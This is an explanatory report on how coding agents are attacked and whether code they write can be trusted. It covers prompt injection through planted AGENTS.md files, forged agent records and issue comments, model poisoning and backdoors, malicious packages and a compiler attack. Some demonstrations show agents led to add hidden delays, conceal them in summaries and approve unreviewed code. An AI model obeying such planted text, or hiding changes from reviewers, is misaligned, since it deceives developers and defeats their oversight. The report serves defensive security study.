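# Whether security tools can establish that AI-generated code is trustworthy when the systems that write it can be attacked

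## What has to be trusted when an AI system writes code

A coding agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and change code. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot can work on a software project for long stretches without a person approving each step. Programmers already have many tools for finding faults in code, but most of them examine only the code, regardless of who wrote it. A coding agent is itself software that an attacker can reach, either through text the agent reads while it works or through a component it depends on. This raises the question of how much a security tool can establish about code when someone may have tampered with the system that produced it.

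### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a web application that leaves users logged in on their old devices after they change their password. The agent opens the bug report, which a customer filed on the project's public issue tracker. It reads the documentation of the library that handles login sessions, installs a newer version of that library from a public package registry, and edits two source files. It runs the project's tests, corrects its edit when one fails, and runs them again. Finally, it proposes merging the change into the main code by opening a pull request, which a colleague or an automatic rule accepts or rejects.

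The language model doesn't touch files directly. It produces text, some of which requests the use of a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. The software around the model, known as the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the Codex harness as providing "the core agent loop and execution logic" for every version of the product. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes that loop in more detail. The harness assembles instructions, project files, the session history and a list of tools, and the model plans an action. The harness then checks whether the action is allowed, carries it out if so, and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. The paper's 2,500 trial runs, on 23 coding tasks, produced 81,155 tool calls, or about 32 per run.

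Every turn of the loop can bring in material that an outsider wrote. Zhu and colleagues sort the entry points by what the attacker controls: the repository and its workflow records, instruction files and skills (reusable prompt files that extend an agent), the interfaces of tools, stored knowledge and memory, external services and dependencies, and the user's own request. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a harness with narrower permissions, adds a channel that is easy to overlook. Whatever a command prints on the screen goes back to the model, so a doctored test runner can feed text to the agent as well as a doctored README file can. For the bug fix, the entry points look like this:

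| Step | What comes in | Who outside the team can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts | Instruction files and skills stored in the project | Anyone whose contribution the project has accepted |
| Agent reads the issue | The bug report and the comments under it | Anyone who can post on the tracker |
| Agent reads the documentation | Explanations and sample code | The library's maintainers, or whoever can alter the page |
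| Agent installs the package | Code that runs on the developer's machine | The maintainers of the package and of everything it depends on |
| Agent runs the tests | Printed results and error messages | Whoever wrote the test tools |
| Every step | The model's own learned behaviour | The model's vendor, and whoever got material into its training data |

The generating system is everything in the middle column, together with the harness and the developer's request. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of software development by plain-language request and identified five boundaries where one party must rely on another: between human and agent, agent and model, agent and tool, local machine and cloud, and agent and the wider software ecosystem. An agent crosses several of these boundaries in a single task, and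 material that an attacker corrupted at one often passes as sound at the next. For example, if the issue contains a false statement about how sessions should work, the agent may base its plan on that statement, write code that follows the plan, and then write a test that confirms the code.

### Prompt injection, supply-chain attacks and backdoors

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In the example, the bug report might contain a genuine complaint followed by a paragraph written for the agent. The attack works because the model receives the developer's request, the issue and the documentation as one sequence of text, and, as Jha and colleagues point out, nothing in that sequence enforces a separation between instructions and data. Filtering is hard because legitimate documentation also contains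 many instructions, such as the commands for installing a library. An attacker does not always need instructions. In context poisoning, which Jha and colleagues treat as a separate threat, a plausible but subtly insecure code example is enough, because the agent takes it for the project's accepted practice.

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises a component that the victim gets from others, such as a package, plugin, dataset or model. The session library would be the obvious target here. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) calls the attack particularly devious when a minor update makes a previously trustworthy component malicious. It also notes that several such attacks have targeted the software that agents run on.

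A backdoor is deliberately hidden behaviour that serves an attacker when some condition holds. It can be in the finished program, such as a login check that also accepts one secret value. It can also be in the model, which then writes sound code unless some feature of a request triggers an insecure version. A backdoor is one possible result of prompt injection or a supply-chain attack.

### How much code this concerns

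Engineering code here means four kinds of text that machines act on: application software; infrastructure configuration, from which a cloud platform sets up servers, networks and access rights; industrial control logic, which runs on the controllers that open valves and start motors; and hardware descriptions, from which design tools derive a chip's circuits. A missed fault is easier to fix in some kinds than in others. A web company can replace a faulty release within the hour, but a chip maker cannot change a circuit already etched into silicon. The evidence also covers some kinds better than others. The development process that Jha and colleagues describe runs from application code to infrastructure templates and cloud deployment, and findings from that setting do not automatically apply to a factory controller.

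The highest recent figure for AI authorship comes from Anthropic, which stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not define a contribution, which could mean a line, an edit or a set of changes, and did not state how much of the generated code reaches production without human edits. The company also acknowledged that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called his own company's figure, 75% of new code in April 2026, "like meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches, according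 to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Anthropic also stated in its filing that its engineers increasingly direct and review work they did not write line by line, and this change matters more here than the exact share.

### Three questions about the same pull request

A colleague reviewing a pull request might want to know whether the code is free of accidental faults, which are common even without an attacker. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) gave five models of that period prompts designed to invite insecure code, and almost half of the resulting snippets contained bugs. The models are now old, and the test was narrow by design. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications built from plain-language requests, in which more than 90% had at least one vulnerability. They argue that this happens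 because training rewards code that runs and satisfies the literal request, while developers usually leave security requirements unstated. For example, an agent told to end old sessions will probably do so, but it may not check that the person asking is entitled to end them.

Whether the code contains deliberately planted faults is a separate question. A missing check looks the same whether the model omitted it by accident or an attacker caused the omission, and Jha and colleagues observe that the harm from poisoned documentation usually resembles an ordinary defect. Accidental faults occur regardless of which checks the team uses, but an adaptive attacker knows those checks and keeps changing the attack until it passes them. A scanner that catches nine accidental faults in ten may therefore catch none of the planted ones. A team can repair an accidental fault and move on, but a planted one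 gives it reason to doubt everything else the same system has generated since the attacker got in.

The colleague might also ask whether the code was made by the process claimed for it, including the model, the version of the harness, the packages and the reviewer. Provenance is a record of where a piece of code came from and how it was made. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced or checked a piece of software. Answering one of the three questions does not answer the others. Code with a true record can still be bad, because an approved model working in an approved environment can forget an access check, and a false record can accompany good code.

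### Inspecting the product or vouching for the process

A team can try to gain confidence in AI-generated code by examining the code itself or by establishing that a sound process produced it. Either way, the conclusion depends on a trusted base, the parts that must be sound for the conclusion to hold. The two approaches have different trusted bases.

To rely on inspection alone, the team would first need a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. Specifying that old sessions end after a password change is manageable, but to exclude a backdoor, the specification would also have to rule out every unintended way of logging in. The check would have to cover every circumstance in which the code may run, because a backdoor can stay inactive during ordinary use. The checking tools would have to be secure from the attacker. If the agent that wrote the fix also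 wrote the tests, or if an AI reviewer reads the same poisoned documentation, a single cause can defeat several supposedly separate checks, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Finally, the code the team inspects would have to match the code that runs. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a compiler that breaks this assumption by adding a backdoor to programs whose source code is clean.

Vouching for the process has more requirements. The model, the harness, the instructions, the retrieved text, the tools and the packages would all have to be free of tampering, and the record attesting to this would have to be true. Jha and colleagues count the integrity of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, among unsolved research problems. The list of requirements also has no obvious end, because AI systems now help build new ones. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists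 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that models could reproduce flaws in future models and that such flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". The process would also have to produce correct code whenever nobody interferes with it, and the figures on accidental faults show that it does not always do so.

### Does the author matter?

On one view, if the checks are good enough, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the code. The closest published statement comes from Ji and colleagues, who want organisations to evaluate all code for security before it enters production, "regardless of authorship". They do not claim that this is sufficient, and they also call for security evaluations of the models. The full view goes further than they do, and there are good arguments for it. A program's behaviour depends on its code and the machine that runs it, not on how the code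 was written. For decades, companies have run open-source code written by strangers whose computers they could not inspect. A buyer who cannot inspect a model's weights can still read a twenty-line change. If someone can state the required property exactly and prove that the code has it, nobody needs to rely on the author's honesty.

On the opposing view, no check of the output can replace securing the system that generates it. Supporters can point to planted faults that common checks miss. Jha and colleagues, for example, describe how poisoned documentation could lead an agent to build a flawed login-token check throughout a codebase, in a form that static analysis does not flag. Adding a second agent to watch the first may not help, because, as Vyskočil and colleagues argue, an attacker who can trick one agent into malicious actions may be able to trick the second as well. An agent that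 runs commands can also do harm before any reviewer sees a pull request. If the new session library had copied the developer's credentials during installation, the twenty changed lines would not show it.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone can write down what the code must not do. A programmer can do this in a few lines for a function that sorts a list, and the first view is then hard to reject. For a web application with logins, payments and administrators, nobody has a complete list of what the code must not do. But the second view requires a secure generating system, and users can rarely confirm today that they have one. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 harnesses, and in 112 of the 400 cases they could not establish whether the mechanism was present. Vyskočil and colleagues do not require the generating system to be secure. They treat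 the model, any instructions injected into it and the code it writes as untrusted, and rely on the host computer, its operating-system kernel and the isolation around the agent. They explicitly leave out of scope whether the vendor's model deserves trust, and they still want human review of the result.

Security tools can be grouped by what they examine. Scanners perform static analysis, searching code for faults without running it. Tests run the program on chosen or generated inputs and compare the results with what the developer expected. Reviewers, human or AI, read a change and judge whether it does what it should and nothing else. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a specification. Protections for the agent restrict what can reach it and what it can do, through measures such as network isolation, limits on commands and filters for injected text. Signatures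 and build records link software to the people, tools and materials that produced it. An assurance case uses the results of all of these in a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

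## How text that an agent reads can change the code it writes

Prompt injection is possible because nothing separates instructions from data in what a model reads, and every tool on that list has to cope with this weakness.

### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

Early telephone networks also had this weakness. They carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who could whistle the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone companies fixed this in the 1980s with a standard that moved the control signals to a separate channel.

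Databases had a similar problem, known as SQL injection. A website that looks up a customer by name sends the database a query, usually in a language called SQL. If the site pastes a visitor's text directly into the query, the visitor can type a piece of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. The remedy is the parameterised query. The site first sends the query with an empty slot for the name, and the database determines what operation to perform before putting the visitor's text into the slot. Because the operation is already fixed, the database can only treat the text as a name to look up.

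A language model has no such slot, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it. The harness labels parts of the input as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, but these labels are tokens too. Training makes the model more likely to follow them, though its design doesn't guarantee that it will.

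To measure how much the labels matter, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained small classifiers to recognise each passage's label from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening in one of OpenAI's smaller open models. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's. The style of the text determined these scores, and the labels made almost no difference.

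In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secrets, the success rate was 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about the source and 70% where they measured the most. Ye and his co-authors also tested attacks that imitate the model's reasoning. Rewording the imitations to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

Vendors train their models to resist injection, which helps, but not reliably enough to serve as a security boundary. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, includes 30 ordinary injection cases, of which 23.3% succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Ye and colleagues suspect that models mostly learn to recognise familiar attacks rather than identify where text came from, which would explain why attackers who keep adapting still succeed. David C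 thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them, and advises limiting what it can do. The measurements so far support this judgement about current models, but it is not a proof about all possible ones.

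### The NVIDIA demonstration

In July 2025, NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, reported a working attack on Codex to OpenAI. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes the test, in which a developer asked Codex to change the greeting in a tiny program written in Go from "Hello, World!" to "Hello OpenAI". The program used a library that the team had made malicious. Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access.

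Building the program ran the library's code, which checked for a sign that it was running inside Codex. If it found none, it behaved normally, so a developer who tried the library on an ordinary computer would have noticed nothing. Inside Codex, it wrote a file called AGENTS.md. Projects use files with this name to give coding agents standing instructions, for example on coding style, and Codex treats them as trusted guidance.

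The planted text said its instructions took precedence over the developer's request. It told the agent to add a five-minute pause at the start of the program and not to mention the pause in its report. Codex added the pause, along with a code comment asking AI summarisers not to mention it. The model that summarised the pull request read the comment along with the code, and its summary omitted the pause.

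The planted file also included an instruction to ignore the developer's request, and the altered program that NVIDIA publishes still prints the original greeting to the world. A summary based on the request, as the file instructed, would therefore describe a change that isn't in the code. Checking the greeting would have exposed this attack, but an attacker could easily let the agent make the requested change as well. A reviewer who reads only the summary would miss the added pause and comment, though both are easy to see in the diff (the list of changed lines) of such a short program. NVIDIA gives no success rate, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

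### Does a compromised dependency make the agent irrelevant?

OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond what an attacker can already do with a compromised dependency and access to a language model. It closed its review in August 2025 and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls OpenAI's assessment fair, and it largely is for the attack as staged. The library was already running code next to the project's files and could have edited them itself. It could also have kept the pause in its own code, which would run whenever the finished program called the library. To make a change that blended in with the surrounding code, the library could have requested one from a language model, although the lack of internet access in NVIDIA's set-up might have prevented that.

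Still, the agent makes a library's harmful code harder to remove and harder to notice. If the code stays in the library, the team can get rid of it by removing the library. That no longer works once the agent has written the code into the team's own files. A library could also edit those files directly, but then nothing would seem to explain the change. When the agent makes the change, it is part of work the developer asked for, and the agent's summary seems to explain it.

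OpenAI's reply is right about compromised dependencies, but they are only one of several ways to put instructions in front of an agent. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, simulated an attack that didn't need one. It gave a coding assistant a sample of social-media posts, one of which contained hidden instructions, and asked for a program to analyse the posts. The assistant wrote a program with a function that fetched commands from an attacker's server and ran them. The function's name suggested that it collected additional data, but a careful reader could find it in the finished code. The attacker had run nothing on the developer's machine beforehand and did not need to know which programming language the developer would use.

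### Damage to the code

The attack on Codex did three kinds of damage. The pause damaged the code, which now did something nobody on the team wanted. The planted instruction file damaged the machine the agent ran on, though only slightly in this case. The misleading summary damaged the evidence that a reviewer receives, which also includes test reports and the agent's claims to have checked something. An attack can do one kind of damage without the others, and a reviewer who examines the finished code can directly find only damage to the code. Even then, the reviewer may not learn what caused it. The library had left its AGENTS.md file outside the project's version history, so a reviewer could have found the pause without knowing where it came from.

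Injected text may damage code less reliably than the demonstrations suggest. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted malicious instruction files in 36 tasks taken from real C and C++ projects. Without mentioning security, the files presented removing defensive checks as good engineering, on the grounds that internal code should trust the data it receives. One version of each file recommended removing the checks and another insisted on it. The researchers ran the tasks with and without the files, using Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and the open-source agent OpenCode with two other models. They then tested whether the code still worked and whether a known crashing input still crashed it.

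The files changed the share of secure solutions by between −8 and +6 percentage points, at most three tasks in either direction, which is well within chance. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one of the two solutions was secure, and in half of those it was the one written with the file. The researchers ran each task only once, so they could have missed a moderate effect, and they warn against concluding that such files are harmless. Perhaps an agent follows a concrete order, such as adding a pause, more readily than a general principle that goes against its habits from training. If the general approach did work, a reviewer would find the missing checks much harder to recognise as an attack than a five-minute pause.

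### Damage to the machine

An attacker may want control of the developer's machine rather than influence over the code. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrates such an attack on Claude Code. 0DIN, Mozilla's network for finding flaws in AI systems, published it in June 2026. The developer downloads an unfamiliar project and asks the agent to get it running. The agent reads the setup notes and installs the required packages. When it tries to use the project, the software stops with an error message and an instruction to run an initialisation command first, which is a common requirement. The agent runs the command, which starts a setup script. The script looks up a text entry in the domain name system, the internet's directory for translating web addresses, and runs that entry as a command.

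That command gave the attacker a live connection to the developer's computer, with the developer's privileges and access to any passwords and keys stored there. The developer saw two routine messages that setup had started and finished. The harmful command was never in the project, and the attacker could replace it at any time by editing the directory entry.

Hall and Engelbrecht are right that no scanner would catch the payload command itself and no human reviewer would see it. But the setup script contains a line that runs whatever the lookup returns, and a reviewer who opened the script could object to that line without knowing what it would fetch. How much the attack depends on AI is also debatable, because a person who followed the same setup notes would have been compromised in the same way. The agent makes a difference by carrying out the whole sequence, including the response to the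 error, while nobody checks the individual steps. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes the attack as a proof of concept.

This attack does not change the code that the agent goes on to write, so even the most thorough review of a later bug fix would not reveal the attack. The attacker would still have the keys needed to make further changes in the developer's name.

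*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a related attack works. The researchers planted scripts in 20 real open-source projects to send a secret from the machine to an outside server, then ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on the projects 1,920 times. The attack succeeded most often, in 45.5% of runs, when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, which are supposed to check the code. The rate was 24.9% for installing and building the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. The researchers attribute the difference between testing and bug fixing to the agent reading and editing selected files when it fixes a bug, but executing the test files without inspecting them when it runs the tests.

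The tests were also the riskiest task when Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, OpenCode and Claude Code, although the overall success rates varied considerably. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn the user more often, but did not clearly reduce the number of successful attacks. The warning often appeared after the script had run.

### Damage to the evidence

Reviewers seldom watch an agent work. They rely on its final report, which an attacker can corrupt without giving the agent any instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) forged information that agents treat as reliable, such as a comment author's name or the record of the agent's earlier actions.

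Their definition distinguishes agent data injection from ordinary prompt injection by how the model treats the attacker's text, which always arrives in data that outsiders can write. In an ordinary prompt injection, the model treats the text as instructions and abandons the developer's task for the attacker's. In agent data injection, it treats the text as trusted data generated by the agent's tools and continues the developer's task using false facts. A monitor that looks for suspicious commands, or for an agent departing from its task, therefore has little to detect in agent data injection.

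Choi and colleagues staged two such attacks on coding agents, and both worked on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one, the attacker posts a comment on a project's issue tracker, formatted so that the model mistakes part of it for a separate comment by the project's maintainer. When a cautious developer tells the agent to apply only the maintainer's fix, the agent runs the attacker's command. The command harms the machine, and the code may show no sign of it.

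The other attack forges the agent's memory of its own work. The attacker submits a pull request containing malicious code and writes a description that imitates the record of an agent fetching and reading a harmless change. When the developer asks for a review, the agent mistakes this imitation for a step it has already completed. It approves the harmless code in the description and merges the malicious code without opening it. The malicious code is not hidden, and a person who read the merged change independently might well catch it, but the developer can no longer rely on the agent's statement that it reviewed the change. The same technique could forge the results of other checks.

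All three agents ask for approval before running a command or merging a change. But the explanation they show the user comes from the same misreading, so it looks like a maintainer's recommendation or a completed review.

Punctuation rules help protect databases from attack, but they offer language models little protection. A database follows strict rules about where one item ends and the next begins, so an attacker must get the punctuation exactly right. Websites can also mark dangerous punctuation so that the database reads it as plain text. Choi and colleagues found that language models often treated the wrong punctuation, or punctuation marked as plain text, as a real boundary. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google returned forged values in 31% to 43% of tests with a common data format.

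In simulated office, banking and travel tasks, 49.1% of data injections succeeded against an agent using GPT-5.2 without added defences, compared with only 0.2% of ordinary instruction injections. This gap suggests that training a model to resist injected commands does not teach it to resist forged facts. Only the strictest defence tested stopped all the data injections, and agents using it completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests, and no success rates are given for the attacks on the three coding agents.

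An agent's report can also mislead when the attacker has not tried to falsify it. In the experiment with malicious instruction files, Santos de Moura and colleagues compared what the agents wrote while reasoning with what they told the developer. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had added no extra checks because the file's instructions called for none, and warned that bad input could still cause a fault. OpenCode mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. In 18 sessions the agent described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but it named the file in its final message in only four of them.

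Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code either. The code was less secure than the versions written without the file in three of the 18 sessions, and more secure in two. In one session, the model decided to disregard the file as adversarial but still wrote insecure code. A reviewer can't tell from the presence or absence of a warning whether an attack affected the code.

### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

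Researchers staged all the attacks described so far, but criminals have begun to use some of the same steps. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports that the security company Socket traced more than 34 malicious packages on three public registries. The packages planted altered instruction files for AI coding tools, much as NVIDIA's library had done a year earlier. The campaign targeted cryptocurrency wallets, login keys and cloud credentials. SC Media describes other malware that gives the victim's AI assistant extra tools whose descriptions contain instructions to hand over credentials silently.

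Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md file, disguised as long, dull engineering guidelines, on a customer's computer. It contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package, which the company's software blocked. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there. In the company's own tests, Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code followed a different file, written by the researchers, about half the time. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, so these rates need independent confirmation.

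In these cases the attackers wanted access to the machine and its credentials, and showed no interest in the code the agent was writing. That access can still lead to altered software. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an attacker put injected text in the title of an issue that an AI agent was sorting for Cline, a coding tool, and a malicious version of Cline appeared on a public registry in February 2026. Reports of an agent spreading harmful code through a team's own projects are harder to find. CodingEagles' *Post-mortem* (2026) describes a malicious package that used prompt injection to hijack the firm's coding agent and insert hidden code into more than eight projects, but the firm is the only source for this account.

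## How models, packages and the agents themselves can be compromised beforehand

An attacker who corrupts an agent's training data, software or instructions in advance does not need to reach the agent while it works. Even if the developer's request, the bug report and the documentation are all genuine, the agent can still write insecure code because of a change made months earlier.

### Training data and model weights

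Coding models learn from large collections of public code, and anyone can publish code. An attacker can therefore poison the training data without access to the vendor, by influencing what the vendor collects. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, describe an attacker who puts doctored code in public repositories and inflates their popularity so that data collectors pick them up. Jha and colleagues mention another inexpensive method, buying expired web domains that a dataset still points to.

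The doctored examples pair an ordinary programming situation with an insecure way of handling it. For example, a developer writing a Python web application might want the model to complete the function that displays a page. An unpoisoned model suggests the framework's standard function, which protects against hostile input. The poisoned model suggests a different call that displays the same page without that protection. Both are valid code, and a casual reader would probably accept either.

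The attacker can train the model to do this whenever the situation arises or, with a backdoor, only when a trigger is present. A trigger can be a particular comment or, in work that Jha and colleagues review, even a style of indentation.

Attackers can also put the behaviour into a model's weights. They take an open model, train it further on their own data or edit its weights directly, and publish the result as an improved version. The attack works only if a victim chooses that model, but if a coding platform adopts it, one compromise reaches every project on the platform.

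Either way, the effect lasts as long as the model stays in use, and the insecure code remains in people's projects after that. According to Jha and colleagues, no scalable method can make a model forget one programming habit without harming its general ability, so the safest remedy is to replace the model. Most of the evidence for these attacks comes from models that complete code in one step, so it is little help in estimating how much doctored code an attacker would need to influence a large commercial agent that tests and revises its own work.

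### What scanning a model can find

Nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights, but a tester can look for patterns in what the model writes. Yan and colleagues' tool, CodeScan, relies on one such pattern. Once a poisoned model has written the first token of the planted code, it usually writes the rest, even without the trigger.

The tester chooses a kind of fault to look for and supplies 20 unfinished programs that an unpoisoned model would complete with secure code. For each token in a large vocabulary, CodeScan adds the token to the end of all 20 programs and collects the scanned model's continuations. It replaces names and values with placeholders, then compares the structure of the continuations line by line. If they share a structure, CodeScan asks a language model, GPT-5 mini, whether the shared code contains the fault. If the answer is yes, CodeScan flags the scanned model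 as poisoned.

CodeScan sorts the continuations into K groups by structure to decide whether they agree on a line. A group is dominant if it has more than five members and at least twice as many as the next largest. If no group is dominant, CodeScan calculates the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of continuations in group i. Entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all groups are the same size. If the entropy is above 85% of that maximum, CodeScan concludes that the continuations share no structure on that line.

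Similar outputs alone do not prove that a model has been compromised, because ordinary code is repetitive. After the word "month", for example, a clean model will often list the months of the year. BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for general language models, looks for repeated wording but does not check whether the code is harmful. In the same tests, it flagged about 70% of the clean models as compromised.

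CodeScan did much better. It flagged all 84 poisoned models with about seven billion parameters, although it sometimes recovered the wrong piece of code. It also detected poisoning at levels too low for the attack to work reliably, so an attacker could not avoid detection by planting fewer examples.

The false-alarm rate on clean models averaged 7.4%. If one model in a hundred were poisoned, a scan of 1,000 models at that rate would flag the ten poisoned ones along with about 73 clean ones. The 7.4% estimate is rough because the researchers had only 27 clean models of this size.

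CodeScan looks for known kinds of vulnerability in situations that the tester supplies, so a clean result can't rule out a planted behaviour that nobody thought to look for. When the researchers trained three differently written versions of one fault into a single model, CodeScan found two and missed the third, which the model seldom wrote. Finding one version is enough to reject a model, but repairing it requires finding the others too.

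CodeScan also uses GPT-5 mini to judge another model, so its users have to trust GPT-5 mini without being able to inspect its training data. In 2024, a technique called CodeBreaker disguised planted faults well enough to pass the scanners and AI detectors of the time, though Yan and colleagues found that newer models recognise most of them.

### Packages with real and invented names

To compromise a package that people already use, an attacker must be able to publish new versions of it. On 24 March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs send requests to many language models through one interface. Developers download LiteLLM more than 95 million times a month, according to *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026). These versions collected login keys, cloud credentials and the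 settings files in which developers often keep passwords. They also contained tools for spreading to other machines and installed a backdoor that could fetch further programs.

Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* reports that TeamPCP obtained the LiteLLM maintainer's publishing credentials by compromising Trivy, an open-source security scanner used in LiteLLM's automated build process. The day before the LiteLLM attack, the group had also compromised extensions from Checkmarx, another maker of security tools, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. Adding a scanner to a build process means trusting another component, often one with access to valuable credentials.

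Security researchers cited in VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* found that the attackers had put the malicious code only in the published packages, so reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed it. The code of a project that used LiteLLM would also have stayed the same, except perhaps for a version number.

The malicious versions were available for about three hours, but the effects could last much longer because removing the package does not disable stolen keys, and the backdoor was designed to stay on the machine. The security company Sonatype advised victims to replace every credential that might have leaked and said that rebuilding affected systems from a known clean state might be safest.

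Attackers can also exploit the plausible but nonexistent package names that models sometimes recommend. Anyone can register an unused name on a public registry and upload malicious code under it. This attack, known as slopsquatting, requires no access to the model, the developer or any existing package. The only trace in the project may be an ordinary-looking line that names the dependency.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek invent package names. He collected 199,840 answers to Python and JavaScript programming questions and checked the package names against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. Commercial models in 2024 had about the same rate, while open models that year averaged 21.7%.

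These figures correct earlier versions of the paper, which gave higher rates largely because they counted some correct code as invented. A Python library can be installed under one name and imported under another, and a check that overlooks this will mistake a real package for an invented one.

All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several vendors. Attackers can't register some of these names, because they belong to an organisation's reserved area or because the registry blocks them. Attackers also seem slow to register invented names. Of 2,282 such names, 25 acquired a real package within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, though Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had since removed.

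Smaller models that developers run on their own computers can do worse, at least on prompts designed to elicit invented names. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found such names in 40% to 73% of cases on these prompts and in 0% to 10% on routine coding. The higher range measures how easily someone can provoke the error and is weak evidence about everyday work.

An agent could check that every package exists before installing it, though Churilov did not test agents that do so. Once an attacker registers the name of a nonexistent package, however, the malicious package passes that check. Jha and colleagues therefore want tools to also verify a package's age, origin and reputation. A long-established library such as LiteLLM would have passed those checks too.

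### Skills and plugins

Many agents can load extensions, such as skills and plugins, written by other people. An attacker can take over an extension that developers already use, or publish a new one that they will install. Unlike an ordinary library, an extension supplies text to the model as well as code to the machine, so while it is loaded it can affect any code the agent writes, including code unrelated to the extension.

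Jha and colleagues describe extensions that change their behaviour after the user has approved them, or report success while concealing a destructive action. Some generate their harmful behaviour only when they run, so a scan before publication may miss it. The effect can return in every session until someone removes the extension, and permissions granted at installation usually still apply after the extension changes. Restricting an extension to one reviewed version helps only if the mechanism that enforces the restriction works.

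Research cited by Jha and colleagues finds that malicious skills commonly try to steal credentials. There is less evidence that they make an agent write worse code, and the planted instruction files that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested had little measurable effect.

### Thompson's compiler

An attack can last longer if the compromised tool also builds its own replacement, as in the compiler attack that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in 1984. A compiler translates the source code people write into a program a computer can run. It is itself a program with source code, and programmers normally use the existing version to build the next one. The attack goes as follows:

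1. The attacker edits the compiler's source code so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. The login program's own source code stays clean.
2. The attacker makes another edit, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it adds both edits to the result.
3. The attacker compiles this doctored source code once and installs the resulting compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both edits from the source code, which is now clean again.
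5. Someone builds a new compiler from the clean source code. The installed compiler recognises what it is compiling and puts both edits back. The new compiler is therefore compromised too, and so is every login program it produces.

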